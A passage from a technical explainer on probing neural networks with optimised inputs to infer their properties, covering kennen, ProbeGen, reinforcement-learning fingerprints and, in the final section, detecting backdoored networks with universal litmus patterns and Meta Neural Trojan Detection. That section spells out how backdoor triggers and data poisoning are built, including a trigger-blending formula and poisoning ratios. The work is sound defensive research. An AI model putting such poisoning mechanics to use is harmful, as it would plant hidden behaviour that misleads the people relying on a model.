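The average is 1.9, so gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the probe left by 0.19, to $-0.29$. There $f$ returns 0.29 and $g$ still returns 0, and the average loss falls to 0.28 before the classifier adjusts. The gap between the outputs equals the probe's distance from zero, so it grows as the probe moves left. The objective doesn't limit how far the probe moves, although the gradient shrinks as the predictions become confident. If the investigator restricts probes to the interval from $-1$ to $1$, this one ends at $-1$.

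If the probe instead starts at $0.5$, both functions return 0.5 and have slope 1. The classifier therefore has to give them the same score, and its best choice is a probability of 0.5 for each. The gradients from $f$ and $g$ then cancel, so the probe stays where it is. If the classifier favours one answer, the probe moves, but only until the classifier stops favouring it. The loss is equally bad for every positive probe, and no gradient points towards the negative side, where the functions differ.

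A probe can also get stuck at a local maximum of the gap. Suppose $g$ has a small bump between 1 and 3, with a height of 0.2 at $x=2$. A probe that starts at 1.5, where the gap is 0.1, moves to the top of the bump, where the gap is 0.2. The gap would be 1 at $x=-1$, but the probe would have to cross a region with no gap to get there. In a large population, ordinary variation between networks could easily hide a gap of 0.2.

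The usual remedy is to start many probes in different places. One good probe is enough here, and if ten probes start at random points between $-1$ and $1$, the chance that they all start on the uninformative side is about one in a thousand. The starting point may also matter less for real networks than in this example, since two trained networks with hundreds of inputs presumably seldom agree exactly over a whole region. Oh and colleagues optimised single images and got similar results whether they started from a digit, random noise or uniform grey.

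Gradients can also be weak when the response vector contains probabilities. The derivative of a class probability $q$ with respect to its own logit is $q(1-q)$, which is nearly zero when the network is almost certain. Kolouri and colleagues use logits, which do not have this problem.

### Optimised images for digit classifiers

Oh and colleagues tested two forms of the idea on their MNIST networks. The first, kennen-i, has no separate property classifier. It optimises one image $x$ so that the digit a network predicts for it indicates the property:

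$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^{784}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_i(x),\,y_i\big).$$

To detect max-pooling, for example, they looked for an image that networks with max-pooling layers classify as "1" and networks without them classify as "0". This works like ordinary classifier training, except that the weights stay fixed while the image changes, and the label describes the network instead of the image. They ran gradient descent for 200 epochs and clipped the pixels to the range from 0 to 1 after every update.

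The target then needs to return only one label for one image. With this label, kennen-i detected max-pooling with 94.8% accuracy and told the two filter sizes apart with 88.5% accuracy. A hundred ordinary images with full probabilities were about as accurate on max-pooling and slightly less accurate on filter size. Oh and colleagues suggest that kennen-i suits these two properties because they are closely tied to the spatial structure of the input. It was much weaker on the other properties, and no better than guessing on ensembles. Each property needs its own image, and a digit classifier's label can distinguish at most ten values of that property.

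The second form, kennen-io, removes these limits by minimising the joint objective with 100 images and the usual property classifier. The classifier first trains for 200 epochs on ordinary digit images. Training then alternates between the images and the classifier every 50 epochs for another 200 epochs. This schedule is meant to keep training stable, because changing the images changes the response vectors, and a classifier fitted to the old vectors may do badly on the new ones.

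The table compares both forms with 100 fixed images, using the same kind of output in each comparison. Changes are in percentage points.

| Property | kennen-i, one image, most likely digit | Change from fixed images | kennen-io, 100 images, full scores | Change from fixed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 43.5% | +12.3 | 88.4% | +7.8 |
| Dropout | 77.0% | +20.1 | 95.8% | +1.2 |
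| Max-pooling layers | 94.8% | +36.0 | 99.5% | +4.6 |
| Filter size | 88.5% | +38.6 | 97.7% | +13.1 |
| Convolutional layers | 54.5% | +15.6 | 80.3% | +13.2 |
| Fully connected layers | 41.0% | +7.3 | 80.2% | +2.9 |
| Number of weights | 32.3% | +12.7 | 45.2% | +3.5 |
| Ensemble | 46.5% | −3.5 | 60.2% | +6.2 |
| Optimiser | 45.7% | +9.6 | 79.3% | +7.5 |
| Batch size | 37.0% | +1.7 | 54.3% | +3.9 |
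| Amount of training data | 42.6% | +9.3 | 84.8% | +11.0 |
| Portion of training data | 29.3% | −1.4 | 95.6% | +5.6 |
| **Average** | **52.7%** | **+13.2** | **80.1%** | **+6.7** |

With kennen-io, average accuracy rises from 73.4% to 80.1%, and accuracy improves for every property. A lucky choice of images can't explain this, since kennen-io beat all 100 of the random image sets that Oh and colleagues compared it with. But the classifier also trained for longer, which may account for part of the gain.

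In the harder splits, where the test networks have settings that no training network has, kennen-io kept between 70% and 92% of its advantage over chance, compared with 64% to 88% for fixed images. One might expect the opposite, because kennen-io's images are tuned so closely to one population of networks. Oh and colleagues had no explanation for the result.

Optimised images also have the practical drawback of looking nothing like ordinary digits, so the owner of a model could notice them among normal queries.

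### Constraints, penalties and random dropout

Clipping the pixel values keeps each probe a valid image. Without such a limit, optimisation can move probes far outside the valid range. On the INR benchmarks, where a probe is a pair of coordinates, some of the directly optimised probes that Kahana and colleagues examined lay far outside the image.

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri and colleagues add a penalty for rough images to the joint objective:

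$$\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(p_j),\qquad R(p)=\lVert\nabla p\rVert_1.$$

$R$ is the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours patches and edges over speckle, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Kolouri and colleagues also applied dropout to the networks in the population while optimising the probes. Dropout switches off some of a network's neurons at random, giving a slightly different network each time, which makes it harder for a probe to depend on the quirks of one network. Image classifiers get a similar benefit from training on rotated or shifted copies of their images. The researchers hoped that dropout would make the probes work across architectures and backdoor triggers.

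Training the same kind of classifier on responses to random noise isolates the effect of optimisation. With ten noise images, the classifier detected backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks with an AUC of 0.59, compared with 1.00 for ten optimised images.

In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) optimise the probes for a backdoor detector called Meta Neural Trojan Detection, a step they call query tuning. They draw ten probes from a Gaussian distribution, then use Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to train the probes and a two-layer classifier together. Leaving the probes untuned lowered the AUC by up to 30%.

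In another version they gave the classifier random weights, froze it, and tuned only the probes, so that an attacker could not know the classifier in advance. This also tests how well the probes work without a trained classifier. Across nine sets of networks the AUC averaged 0.96, compared with 0.97 when the classifier was trained too. Like the kennen-i results, this suggests that well-chosen inputs can replace much of what the classifier would otherwise have to learn.

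### Text and other discrete inputs

Gradient descent adjusts an image by small amounts, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter. It can't be applied directly to text, because text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, with nothing in between.

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by optimising embeddings instead of words. An embedding is the vector of numbers into which a language network first converts a word. In their movie-review classifiers, each embedding has 300 numbers. These numbers can vary continuously, so they optimise a sequence of embedding vectors in the same way as an image and feed it into the network just after the embedding layer. All their networks use the same pretrained embeddings, so a given vector has the same meaning in each.

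An optimised vector will almost never match the embedding of a real word, so the investigator can't enter it through an ordinary chat interface. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they need white-box access to the target's embedding layer. Their text experiments are therefore not black-box in the sense that their image experiments are. The investigator could replace each vector with the nearest real word, but the resulting sentence might no longer separate the networks.

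Instead of using gradients, one can choose probes from a pool of real questions, as Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) do for language models in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*. They put every question in the pool to a set of models and convert the answers to vectors. For each question and each pair of models, they measure the distance between the two answers, which gives a matrix with one row per question and one column per pair. They then use a singular value decomposition to find the main pattern of differences between the models and to weight each question by how strongly it shows that pattern. They keep the questions with large weights.

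On three classification tasks, the questions Helm and colleagues kept led to fewer errors than random questions from the pool, and the questions they rejected led to more. However, the selection step uses only the distances between answers, not the models' labels. It finds questions on which the models differ, which helps only if the property being predicted is a major source of those differences. In all three tasks, they had built the models to differ in that property. The method also can only choose questions from the pool, whereas gradient descent on images can produce inputs better than any in a starting pool.

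### Learned probing states in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning reached the same objective while working on a different problem. A policy is a function, here a neural network, that takes the state of an environment and outputs an action. A policy's return is the total reward it collects. Measuring the return requires running the policy many times, so Harb and colleagues trained a network to predict the return instead. They feed each policy a set of artificial states, called probing states, and join the resulting actions into a vector they call a fingerprint. The probing states start as random noise, and gradient descent updates them along with the predictor at every step.

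In Cart Pole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, 20 probing states and two actions give a fingerprint of 40 numbers. Harb and colleagues trained the predictor on randomly initialised policies with returns of at most 30 out of a possible 100. They then froze the predictor and the probing states, and used gradients to change a policy's weights to raise its predicted return. The policies reached nearly the maximum return. The same procedure failed when the predictor read the flattened weights of policies with a hidden layer.

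*Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) describes an advantage of using the gradient this way. The predicted return depends on a policy only through its actions in the probing states, so the gradient has no component along weight changes that leave those actions the same. *Deterministic Exploration via Stationary Bellman Error Maximization* (2024) extends the method from policies to networks that estimate the value of each action. Herrmann and colleagues adapt it to recurrent networks, which process sequences, by learning sequences of probes. They also study probes that depend on the network's earlier outputs.

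Faccio, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) compare the predictor to a teacher who learns which questions to ask and how to mark the answers in *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. In one experiment, they treated MNIST classifiers as policies and their negative loss as the reward. The probing states started as noise and developed shapes resembling digits. The predictor can learn which inputs matter even from very poor networks. In another experiment, they trained it on random classifiers that were at most 12% accurate, then used its gradients to raise a new classifier's accuracy to about 65%.

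They also tested how much of a policy's behaviour a few probing states capture. In Swimmer, a simulated worm that has to move forward, they recorded a strong policy's actions in three learned states and trained a new network on those three examples alone. The new network achieved a return of 355, compared with 364 for the original. Five states were enough for a good policy in Hopper, a one-legged robot, but in Walker, a two-legged robot, the predictor needed at least 50 probing states to guide a policy to a return above 2,000.

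## Why optimised probes overfit, and how a shared generator helps

Oh and colleagues found that they learned more about a network from 100 optimised images than from any random set of digits they tried. Kahana and colleagues optimised 64 or 128 probes directly on the four standard benchmarks, then replaced them with random inputs and trained only the classifier. The random inputs worked almost as well.

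For the INRs, the random inputs were points drawn uniformly from the image, with both coordinates between −1 and 1. For the CNNs, they were synthetic "dead leaves" images. A program makes each image by dropping opaque shapes of random size and position on top of one another, like leaves on the ground. The images have flat regions and sharp edges, as photographs do, but no recognisable objects.

| Benchmark | 64 optimised | 64 random | 128 optimised | 128 random |
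|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST INR (accuracy) | 0.873 | 0.899 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Fashion-MNIST INR (accuracy) | 0.784 | 0.832 | 0.808 | 0.856 |
| CIFAR10-GS (tau) | 0.933 | 0.918 | 0.936 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR10 Wild Park (tau) | 0.885 | 0.882 | 0.889 | 0.893 |

Each score is an average over five runs. On Fashion-MNIST, optimising the probes lowered accuracy by almost five points, well beyond the variation between runs. The differences on MNIST and Wild Park are within that variation. Kahana and colleagues conclude that learned probes are no better than random ones, but on CIFAR10-GS the learned probes were clearly better, by 0.015 to 0.019, with a variation between runs of about 0.001.

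Random inputs work unusually well on some of these tasks. An INR probe has only two coordinates to optimise, and 128 random points already sample about a sixth of a 784-pixel image. The table shows that investigators should always compare optimised probes with random ones, because a high score alone doesn't mean the optimisation helped. It doesn't show that optimising probes is pointless in general, since random inputs can also be nearly useless, as the noise images were in Kolouri and colleagues' backdoor experiment.

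### How a probe can overfit

Kahana and colleagues suspected that the probes had overfitted, adapting to the particular networks in the population and working less well on new ones.

One reason optimised probes overfit is that direct optimisation can adjust every pixel of every probe independently. A set of 128 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 393,216 adjustable values, so gradient descent can reach inputs that look nothing like photographs. The probes learned on Wild Park showed "low-level, almost adversarial patterns", the kind of speckle that can strongly change a network's output without looking like anything to a person.

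The explanation also requires some of the networks' responses to correlate with their labels by chance. Suppose two networks compute $|x|$ and two compute $\max(0,x)$, and training happened to leave both of the first pair with a bump, 0.3 high, at $x=1.7$. A probe at 1.7 returns 2.0 for the first pair and 1.7 for the second. A probe at $-0.3$ returns 0.3 and 0. Both probes separate the pairs by the same margin, so a classifier can reach the same training loss with either. But new networks will have their bumps elsewhere, and only the probe at $-0.3$ will still separate the two kinds of network.

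Such accidents are more likely when there are more places to search and fewer networks. Suppose each network has a bump at any given place with probability one half, regardless of its label. The chance that the bumps at one place divide four networks exactly by label is 1 in 8, so a search over 100 places will find about a dozen such places. With 20 networks, the chance at each place is about 1 in 500,000. The benchmarks have thousands of networks, which makes a perfect accidental match practically impossible, but gradient descent could still combine many weak matches across hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

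Finally, the overfitting has to be large enough to cancel the gains from optimisation. Kahana and colleagues measured the generalisation gap, the difference between a method's score on the networks used for training and its score on new ones. The gap was larger for direct optimisation than for any method they tried that generates probes with a shared network. This is some evidence against another explanation, that the probes trained badly because the classifier had to keep adjusting as they changed. Bad training would also lower the score on the training networks, and there is no obvious reason it would widen the gap.

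### One generator for all the probes

Kahana and colleagues propose a method called ProbeGen, short for deep linear probe generators. It keeps the joint objective and the classifier but changes what the optimiser adjusts. A training step works as follows:

1. Each probe $i$ has its own code $z_i$, a list of 32 adjustable numbers. A single generator network $G$ turns every code into an input, $p_i=G(z_i)$.
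2. The program runs the networks on these inputs and computes the classifier's loss, as in direct optimisation.
3. It works backwards from the loss to the probes, also as before, and then on through $G$ to the codes.
4. It adjusts the codes, the weights of $G$ and the classifier together.

After training, the investigator computes the $k$ probes once and can discard the generator and the codes. Testing a target network then takes $k$ queries, as with any other set of $k$ fixed probes.

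A generator with a single linear layer, $p_i=Wz_i$, is enough to show the effect of sharing. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to probe $i$. Direct optimisation with step size $\eta$ moves the probe by $-\eta g_i$. With the generator, the same step changes both $W$ and $z_i$, and for small $\eta$ the probe moves by

$$\Delta p_i\approx-\eta\Big(WW^{T}g_i+\sum_{j}(z_j\cdot z_i)\,g_j\Big).$$

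The first term moves the probe mainly along patterns that $W$ already produces. The sum applies each probe's gradient to the other probes as well, most strongly to those with similar codes. A change that helps one probe by exploiting a coincidence in the training data therefore also shifts other probes, where it may well raise the loss. When a pattern is useful to many probes, their gradients add up to reinforce it.

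The architecture of $G$ depends on the kind of input. For INR coordinates it has two fully connected layers with a hidden width of 32. For images it has five or six transposed convolutions, arranged much like those in DCGAN, an early image-generating network. For each number in a coarse grid, a transposed convolution adds a small learned pattern, scaled by that number, to a finer grid. Each layer doubles the height and width, so the early layers set the broad layout and the later ones fill in detail. Neighbouring pixels depend on many of the same coarse numbers, which gives the probes local structure without the need for photographs.

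Image generators normally have a nonlinear activation function between layers. Kahana and colleagues removed these functions to restrict the probes, since activations make a generator more expressive. Without them, the generator is a linear map from 32 numbers to 3,072 pixel values, so all 128 probes are weighted sums of the same 32 images, plus one constant image if the layers have bias terms. Directly optimised probes don't have this restriction.

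### Why stacked linear layers change the result

Two linear layers in a row compute $W_2(W_1z)=(W_2W_1)z$, which a single layer with the matrix $W_2W_1$ could also compute. Unless a narrow middle layer limits the rank of the product, a generator with stacked linear layers can express the same functions as one with a single layer. But gradient descent updates $W_1$ and $W_2$ rather than their product, so it follows a different path and can end at a different solution.

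A single number $w$ is enough to show this. Write it as a product of $N$ equal positive factors, $w=a^N$, and let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to $w$. By the chain rule, each factor moves at the rate $-a^{N-1}g$, and $w$ changes $Na^{N-1}$ times as fast as one factor, so

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-N a^{2N-2}g=-N\,w^{\,2-2/N}\,g.$$

With one factor, the speed at which $w$ moves does not depend on its size, but with more factors, large values move quickly and small ones hardly move.

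*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (Arora, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proved that the singular values of a product of $N$ matrices follow the same law. Each singular value measures how strongly a matrix passes on one of several separate patterns, and the number of nonzero singular values is the matrix's rank. Suppose two patterns have singular values of 1 and 0.01 and would reduce the loss equally well. With a single matrix, both values grow at the same speed. With two factors, the larger grows 100 times as fast as the smaller, and with three, about 460 times as fast. Training therefore tends to end with a few large singular values and many close to zero.

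Arora and colleagues tested this on matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the hidden entries of a matrix from the visible ones. They used 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 or 10. Products of three or four matrices recovered the hidden entries much more accurately than products of two when few entries were visible, but all of them did well when many were. So the bias towards low rank helped most when data was scarce, and it helped because the true matrix had low rank.

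ProbeGen resembles this setting more closely than one might expect. If the columns of $P$ are the probes and the columns of $Z$ are their codes, a fully connected generator without biases gives

$$P=W_N\cdots W_1Z.$$

Direct optimisation adjusts $P$ itself, a product of depth one, while a generator with $N$ layers gives a product of depth $N+1$. The theory would then predict that the generator's probes are built from a few shared patterns.

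However, the proof assumes a fixed loss function, very small training steps, and factors that start in balance, which is approximately true when they all start near zero. ProbeGen's loss changes as the classifier learns, and its image generators reuse weights across positions, so the entries of their layer matrices can't vary independently. Arora and colleagues cite a different result for convolutional linear classifiers, in which gradient descent favours solutions made of few spatial frequencies. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2020) shows that the low-rank approximation holds over particular intervals of training time, which suggests that the stopping point matters too. It also describes a general theory of such biases in deep learning as currently out of reach. The theory is a reason to try linear generators, but only experiments can show whether they produce better probes.

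### Generated probes against directly optimised ones

With 128 probes, ProbeGen raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 0.808 to 0.877 and tau on Wild Park from 0.889 to 0.932. The Wild Park gain means that the predictor put 3.4% of network pairs in the wrong order, down from 5.6%. ProbeGen also raised the score on MNIST from 0.955 to 0.984 and on CIFAR10-GS from 0.936 to 0.957, and it outscored the weight-reading methods in the same study with much less computation.

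Kahana and colleagues varied the number of probes on two of the benchmarks:

| Probes | Fashion-MNIST, optimised directly | Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen | Wild Park, optimised directly | Wild Park, ProbeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| 32 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| 64 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| 128 | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

On Fashion-MNIST, 32 generated probes beat 128 directly optimised ones by almost four points, and 16 did about as well as the 128. On Wild Park, 16 generated probes beat 128 directly optimised ones, and adding more generated probes hardly helped. The generator also made results more consistent between runs. With 16 probes on Fashion-MNIST, the variation was 0.043 for direct optimisation and 0.006 for ProbeGen.

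Where directly optimised probes did worse than random ones, random probes are the stricter comparison. On Fashion-MNIST, 128 random probes scored 0.856, better than 32 generated probes and only slightly worse than 64. At equal numbers, ProbeGen led random probes by about 0.03 with 64 probes and 0.02 with 128. The saving in queries is therefore closer to a factor of two than to the factor of eight suggested by the comparison with direct optimisation. On Wild Park, 128 random dead leaves images scored 0.893, so the generator's advantage is just as clear against random images as against direct optimisation.

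Sarangi and colleagues later tested ProbeGen with between 16 and 256 probes on several benchmarks. Its scores generally rose only weakly with the number of probes. Each point in their plots comes from a single run, so small differences between neighbouring points mean little.

### Removing one part at a time

Unlike direct optimisation, ProbeGen produces its probes with a shared generator, which is linear, has several layers and, for images, is convolutional. Kahana and colleagues changed some of these features separately.

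One experiment restored the activation functions between the generator's convolutional layers. The two versions have the same layers, so the comparison isolates the effect of linearity. With activations, the generalisation gap was larger and the scores were lower, although the gap was still smaller than with no generator. The probes also looked more repetitive, with small patterns recurring across the image. This supports the overfitting explanation fairly directly, because the more expressive generator could produce a wider range of probes and did worse on new networks.

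In another experiment, they replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers and kept the generator linear. A fully connected layer can represent any convolution of the same size, so this version is less restricted, and it has no built-in tendency to treat neighbouring pixels alike. It did worse than ProbeGen at every depth they compared, and its probes showed very little structure even with five layers.

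The comparison is imperfect because the two generators differ in width as well as locality. A fully connected generator with the same layer sizes as ProbeGen overfitted severely, so Kahana and colleagues gave it narrower layers. The wider version was deep and linear, and its probes were still mixtures of at most 32 images, so depth and linearity were not enough to prevent overfitting. For images, the convolutions seem to account for much of the reduction in overfitting.

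The effect of depth is the hardest to interpret. The probes gradually developed larger and more coherent shapes as the convolutional generator gained layers, but each extra layer both alters the path of gradient descent, as in the matrix experiments, and adds a coarser level at which distant pixels share values. Extra layers in a fully connected linear generator mostly change only the path, and they produced little visible structure. This suggests that the structure in ProbeGen's images comes more from the hierarchy of scales than from any bias towards low rank.

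### What the classifier appears to use

For the MNIST INRs, the probes and outputs are easy to inspect because each output is the brightness at a known point. Kahana and colleagues drew the outputs at their coordinates and left the rest of the image grey. ProbeGen placed its points around the middle, where the digits are, and a person could read the digit from less than 20% of the pixels. Direct optimisation scattered its points, some of them outside the image.

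An INR's training never constrains its values outside the image. These values depend on factors such as the random starting weights, so they carry little information about the digit, but they may differ enough between networks for the classifier to memorise individual training examples. The classifier has about 300,000 weights, which is enough to do this. Even without memorisation, wasted probes would lower the score because fewer of the 128 points would carry information.

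For CNNs, much of the information about accuracy is in how sharp the predictions are. A uniform prediction over ten classes has an entropy of 2.30, while one that gives 91% to a single class and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of 0.50. The entropy-only classifier that Kahana and colleagues trained on Wild Park received 128 entropies per network instead of 1,280 probabilities.

Its tau of 0.877 is close to the 0.889 that directly optimised probes achieved with the full probabilities, and to the 0.893 for dead leaves images. This similarity may explain why optimisation made so little difference on this benchmark. If the classifier relies mainly on how confident a network is, many kinds of image will work, including synthetic ones that resemble no class. ProbeGen's gain from 0.877 to 0.932 must come from information that entropy leaves out, such as which classes a network assigns the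 highest probabilities on a given image.

### Other explanations and untested alternatives

The INR results fit the overfitting explanation less well than the image results do, at least if overfitting comes from too many adjustable values in the probes. A set of 128 directly optimised coordinates has only 256 such values, whereas ProbeGen has about 5,200 for the same task, counting the codes and the generator's weights. The generator also doesn't restrict where the points can go, because a linear map from 32 numbers to two can produce any pair of coordinates. Low rank doesn't explain the results either, because the matrix of coordinates has only two rows, and reducing its rank to one would put all the points on one line.

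ProbeGen must therefore find better coordinates because it searches differently. Where the search starts could be part of the reason. A generator with small initial weights would place all its points near the centre of the image, where the digits and clothes are, and points that start there might never leave the image. If so, starting directly optimised points near the centre, or clipping them to the image, would recover much of the gain without a generator.

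There are untested alternatives to the generator for image probes too. Kolouri and colleagues penalised rough images and applied dropout to the networks in the population, while Oh and colleagues clipped pixel values and alternated between training the probes and training the classifier. Other options include stopping the optimisation early, starting from dead leaves images, or restricting the probes to mixtures of a few fixed smooth patterns. Kahana and colleagues compared ProbeGen with plain direct optimisation, so their results show that regularising the probes helps, but not that a deep linear generator is the best way to do it. Arora and colleagues note that no penalty term exactly reproduces the path of gradient descent for products of three or more matrices, but a penalty could still lead to probes that are just as good.

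All of the networks in these experiments are small, and even the CNNs have only three to five layers. Sarangi and colleagues tested ProbeGen on a somewhat wider range of networks. It identified the class of a CIFAR-10 photograph from its INR 57% of the time, and it ranked small Transformers by accuracy with a tau of 0.898 for digit classifiers and 0.885 for news article classifiers. However, their main comparisons don't include directly optimised or random probes, so they don't show how much the generator contributed.

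Most work on larger models takes a different approach. *The Reference Matters* (2026), which classifies models from individual weight matrices, leaves ProbeGen out of its comparison because ProbeGen passes its probes through the entire model. Han and colleagues credit ProbeGen with better generalisation across architectures. The Wild Park scores support this for a mixed population of small CNNs, but they don't measure how well probes trained on small networks would work on much larger ones.

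An investigator also needs a suitable generator for each kind of input. Convolutions suit images because nearby pixels are related, but coordinates needed a different generator. For audio, Kahana and colleagues suggest adding a term that keeps the signal consistent over time. For text, they expect the generator may need pretraining on language, which would make it much larger than the few linear layers that work for images. Tables of unrelated measurements, such as medical records, have no obvious neighbourhood structure, so it is unclear what a generator for them should build in.

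## Detecting backdoored networks

Backdoors are harder to probe for than accuracy. A network's confidence on almost any image gives some indication of its accuracy, but a backdoored network behaves like a clean one until the trigger appears, and an investigator who doesn't know the trigger can't put it in the probes. A finite set of probes can also miss a difference between two networks. Even so, two groups reported in 2019 that about ten optimised probes were enough to detect most of the backdoored networks they tested.

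### How a probe without the trigger could work

Suppose the trigger is a patch of 25 white pixels in a corner that is black in ordinary images. One hidden neuron adds up these pixels and subtracts a threshold $b$,

$$h=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{25}-b),$$

and a large output weight carries $h$ to the score for "seven". On an ordinary digit the sum is 0, so $h$ is 0 and the output is the same as a clean network's. With the trigger, $h$ is $25-b$, and the answer becomes "seven".

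Training barely constrains $b$, because every training image contains either the whole patch or none of it. If $b$ is 23, the network responds only to a nearly complete trigger, and a probe is very unlikely to match an unknown trigger by luck because there are $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) black-and-white patterns of this size. If $b$ is 5, six white pixels in the right area are enough to change the output. A fixed probe can therefore work without containing the trigger, as long as the network also responds to rough approximations of it.

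Kolouri and colleagues suggest that optimisation turns each probe into a collection of many trigger-like features. A CNN responds to a feature in nearly the same way wherever it appears, so a single image can test for many triggers at once. A 32-by-32-pixel image has room for 36 separate 5-by-5 patches. They offer this explanation as an intuition, and their experiments test it only indirectly.

### Universal litmus patterns

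Kolouri and colleagues call their probes universal litmus patterns. They consider an adversary who supplies a trained network containing a backdoor. The backdoor makes the network classify images of a source class, such as stop signs, as a target class, such as speed limits, when the images carry a trigger. The investigator doesn't know the source class, the target class, or the trigger, and has no access to the training data.

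They trained 1,800 to 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, except for CIFAR-10, where they trained 1,000. Half the networks had a backdoor. These performed about as well as the clean ones on ordinary images, and their triggers worked more than 90% of the time.

The triggers were 20 small patches, 7 by 7 pixels for Tiny-ImageNet (a set of photographs in 200 classes) and 5 by 5 for the other datasets. Ten of the patches appeared only in the networks used to optimise the probes, and the other ten only in the test networks, so a high score can't come from memorising particular triggers. For traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the pairs of source and target classes also differed between the two groups.

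The table gives the AUC for different numbers of probes. It also includes a version of Neural Cleanse, an earlier method that searches each network for a patch that would work as a trigger.

| Networks | 1 noise image | 5 noise images | 10 noise images | 1 optimised probe | 5 optimised probes | 10 optimised probes | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
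| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Traffic signs, VGG type | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet type | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not tested |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 | not tested |

Five optimised probes were nearly always as good as ten, but one was often too few. On the ResNet-type traffic sign networks, a single probe did hardly better than guessing. Random noise was close to useless on every dataset except MNIST, so optimising the probes matters for detecting backdoors.

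In the MNIST row, though, one image of random noise detected backdoors as well as one optimised probe did, although noise presumably looks little like any trigger. This may be because the backdoored networks had, by default, trained on one poisoned image for every two clean ones, or a similarly high ratio, which could change their behaviour even on images without the trigger. When Kolouri and colleagues reduced the ratio of poisoned to clean images to 1%, the score for noise fell to almost 0.60, while the score for five optimised probes stayed above 0.95.

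Checking a traffic sign network took about 20 milliseconds with the probes and about 30 minutes with the researchers' version of Neural Cleanse. That version runs a separate optimisation for every pair of source and target classes, and 43 kinds of sign make 1,806 pairs. It was also less accurate than the probes, even though the researchers supplied it with the trigger's size.

They then tested the traffic sign probes on networks with random depths and widths. Probes optimised on one fixed architecture still detected backdoors in these networks. Probes optimised on VGG networks also worked on ResNets, and vice versa, but with some loss of sensitivity. Changing the trigger size reduced detection performance more. Five probes optimised on networks with 7 by 7 triggers detected 5 by 5 triggers with an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse test gave 0.80.

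### Sampling the attacks in advance

All of Kolouri and colleagues' triggers were small opaque patches. A real attacker might use something else, such as a faint pattern over the whole image. Xu and colleagues dealt with this in Meta Neural Trojan Detection by training on a wide random sample of attacks, a technique they call jumbo learning. For each backdoored network in the population, a program draws an attack at random and applies it to some of the training examples:

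$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\big((1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha x\big),\qquad y'=y_t.$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, $t$ is the trigger's pattern, $\alpha$ is its transparency, and $y_t$ is the class the attacker wants. If $m$ covers a small square and $\alpha$ is 0, the pattern replaces that part of the image. If $m$ covers the whole image and $\alpha$ is 0.9, a pixel of 0.5 under a pattern value of 1 becomes 0.55, which is hard to notice. The program also samples the proportion of poisoned examples. The same formula works for sound, where the mask marks a stretch of time.

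For each task, Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks, then optimised ten probes together with a two-layer classifier. They assumed that the investigator has little data, since someone with plenty could train a network instead of downloading one. They therefore trained this population on 2% of the available examples, and the target networks on a separate 50%. On CIFAR-10, clean networks in the population were 39% accurate, compared with 61% for the clean targets.

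Another version of the detector trains only on clean networks. It learns what normal response vectors look like and flags any network whose vector differs, so it needs no assumptions about the attack.

| Task | Trigger | AUC with sampled attacks | AUC with clean networks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| MNIST digits | Blended over the image | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
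| CIFAR-10 photographs | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Blended over the image | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Spoken commands | Short stretch of sound | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Spoken commands | Blended over the recording | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Electricity use | A few hours | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Electricity use | Blended over the record | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | One or two words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

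With sampled attacks, the average is just over 0.97. The version trained on clean networks did well on electricity records but was no better than guessing in two other cases. Xu and colleagues do not identify the reason. The clean targets had trained on 25 times as much data, so this classifier may have rated them as unusual as the backdoored ones.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with four earlier detectors, and it did best on every task except film reviews, where Spectral Signatures reached 0.96. Spectral Signatures, however, has to inspect the training data. Of the four detectors, only Neural Cleanse was built to judge whole networks. The other three look for poisoned training examples or inputs, so Xu and colleagues had to adapt them. They call a direct comparison with two of these three, including Spectral Signatures, unfair.

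Preparing the detector for MNIST took about 14 hours, almost all of it spent training the population at 12 seconds per network. Each check then took 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse, so the detector takes less time overall once it has checked about 860 networks. This suits a public hub that screens many networks for the same task, but a customer with one network to check would do better with Neural Cleanse. Detection was already fairly good on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a smaller population of 128 clean and 128 backdoored networks, which take less than an hour to train.

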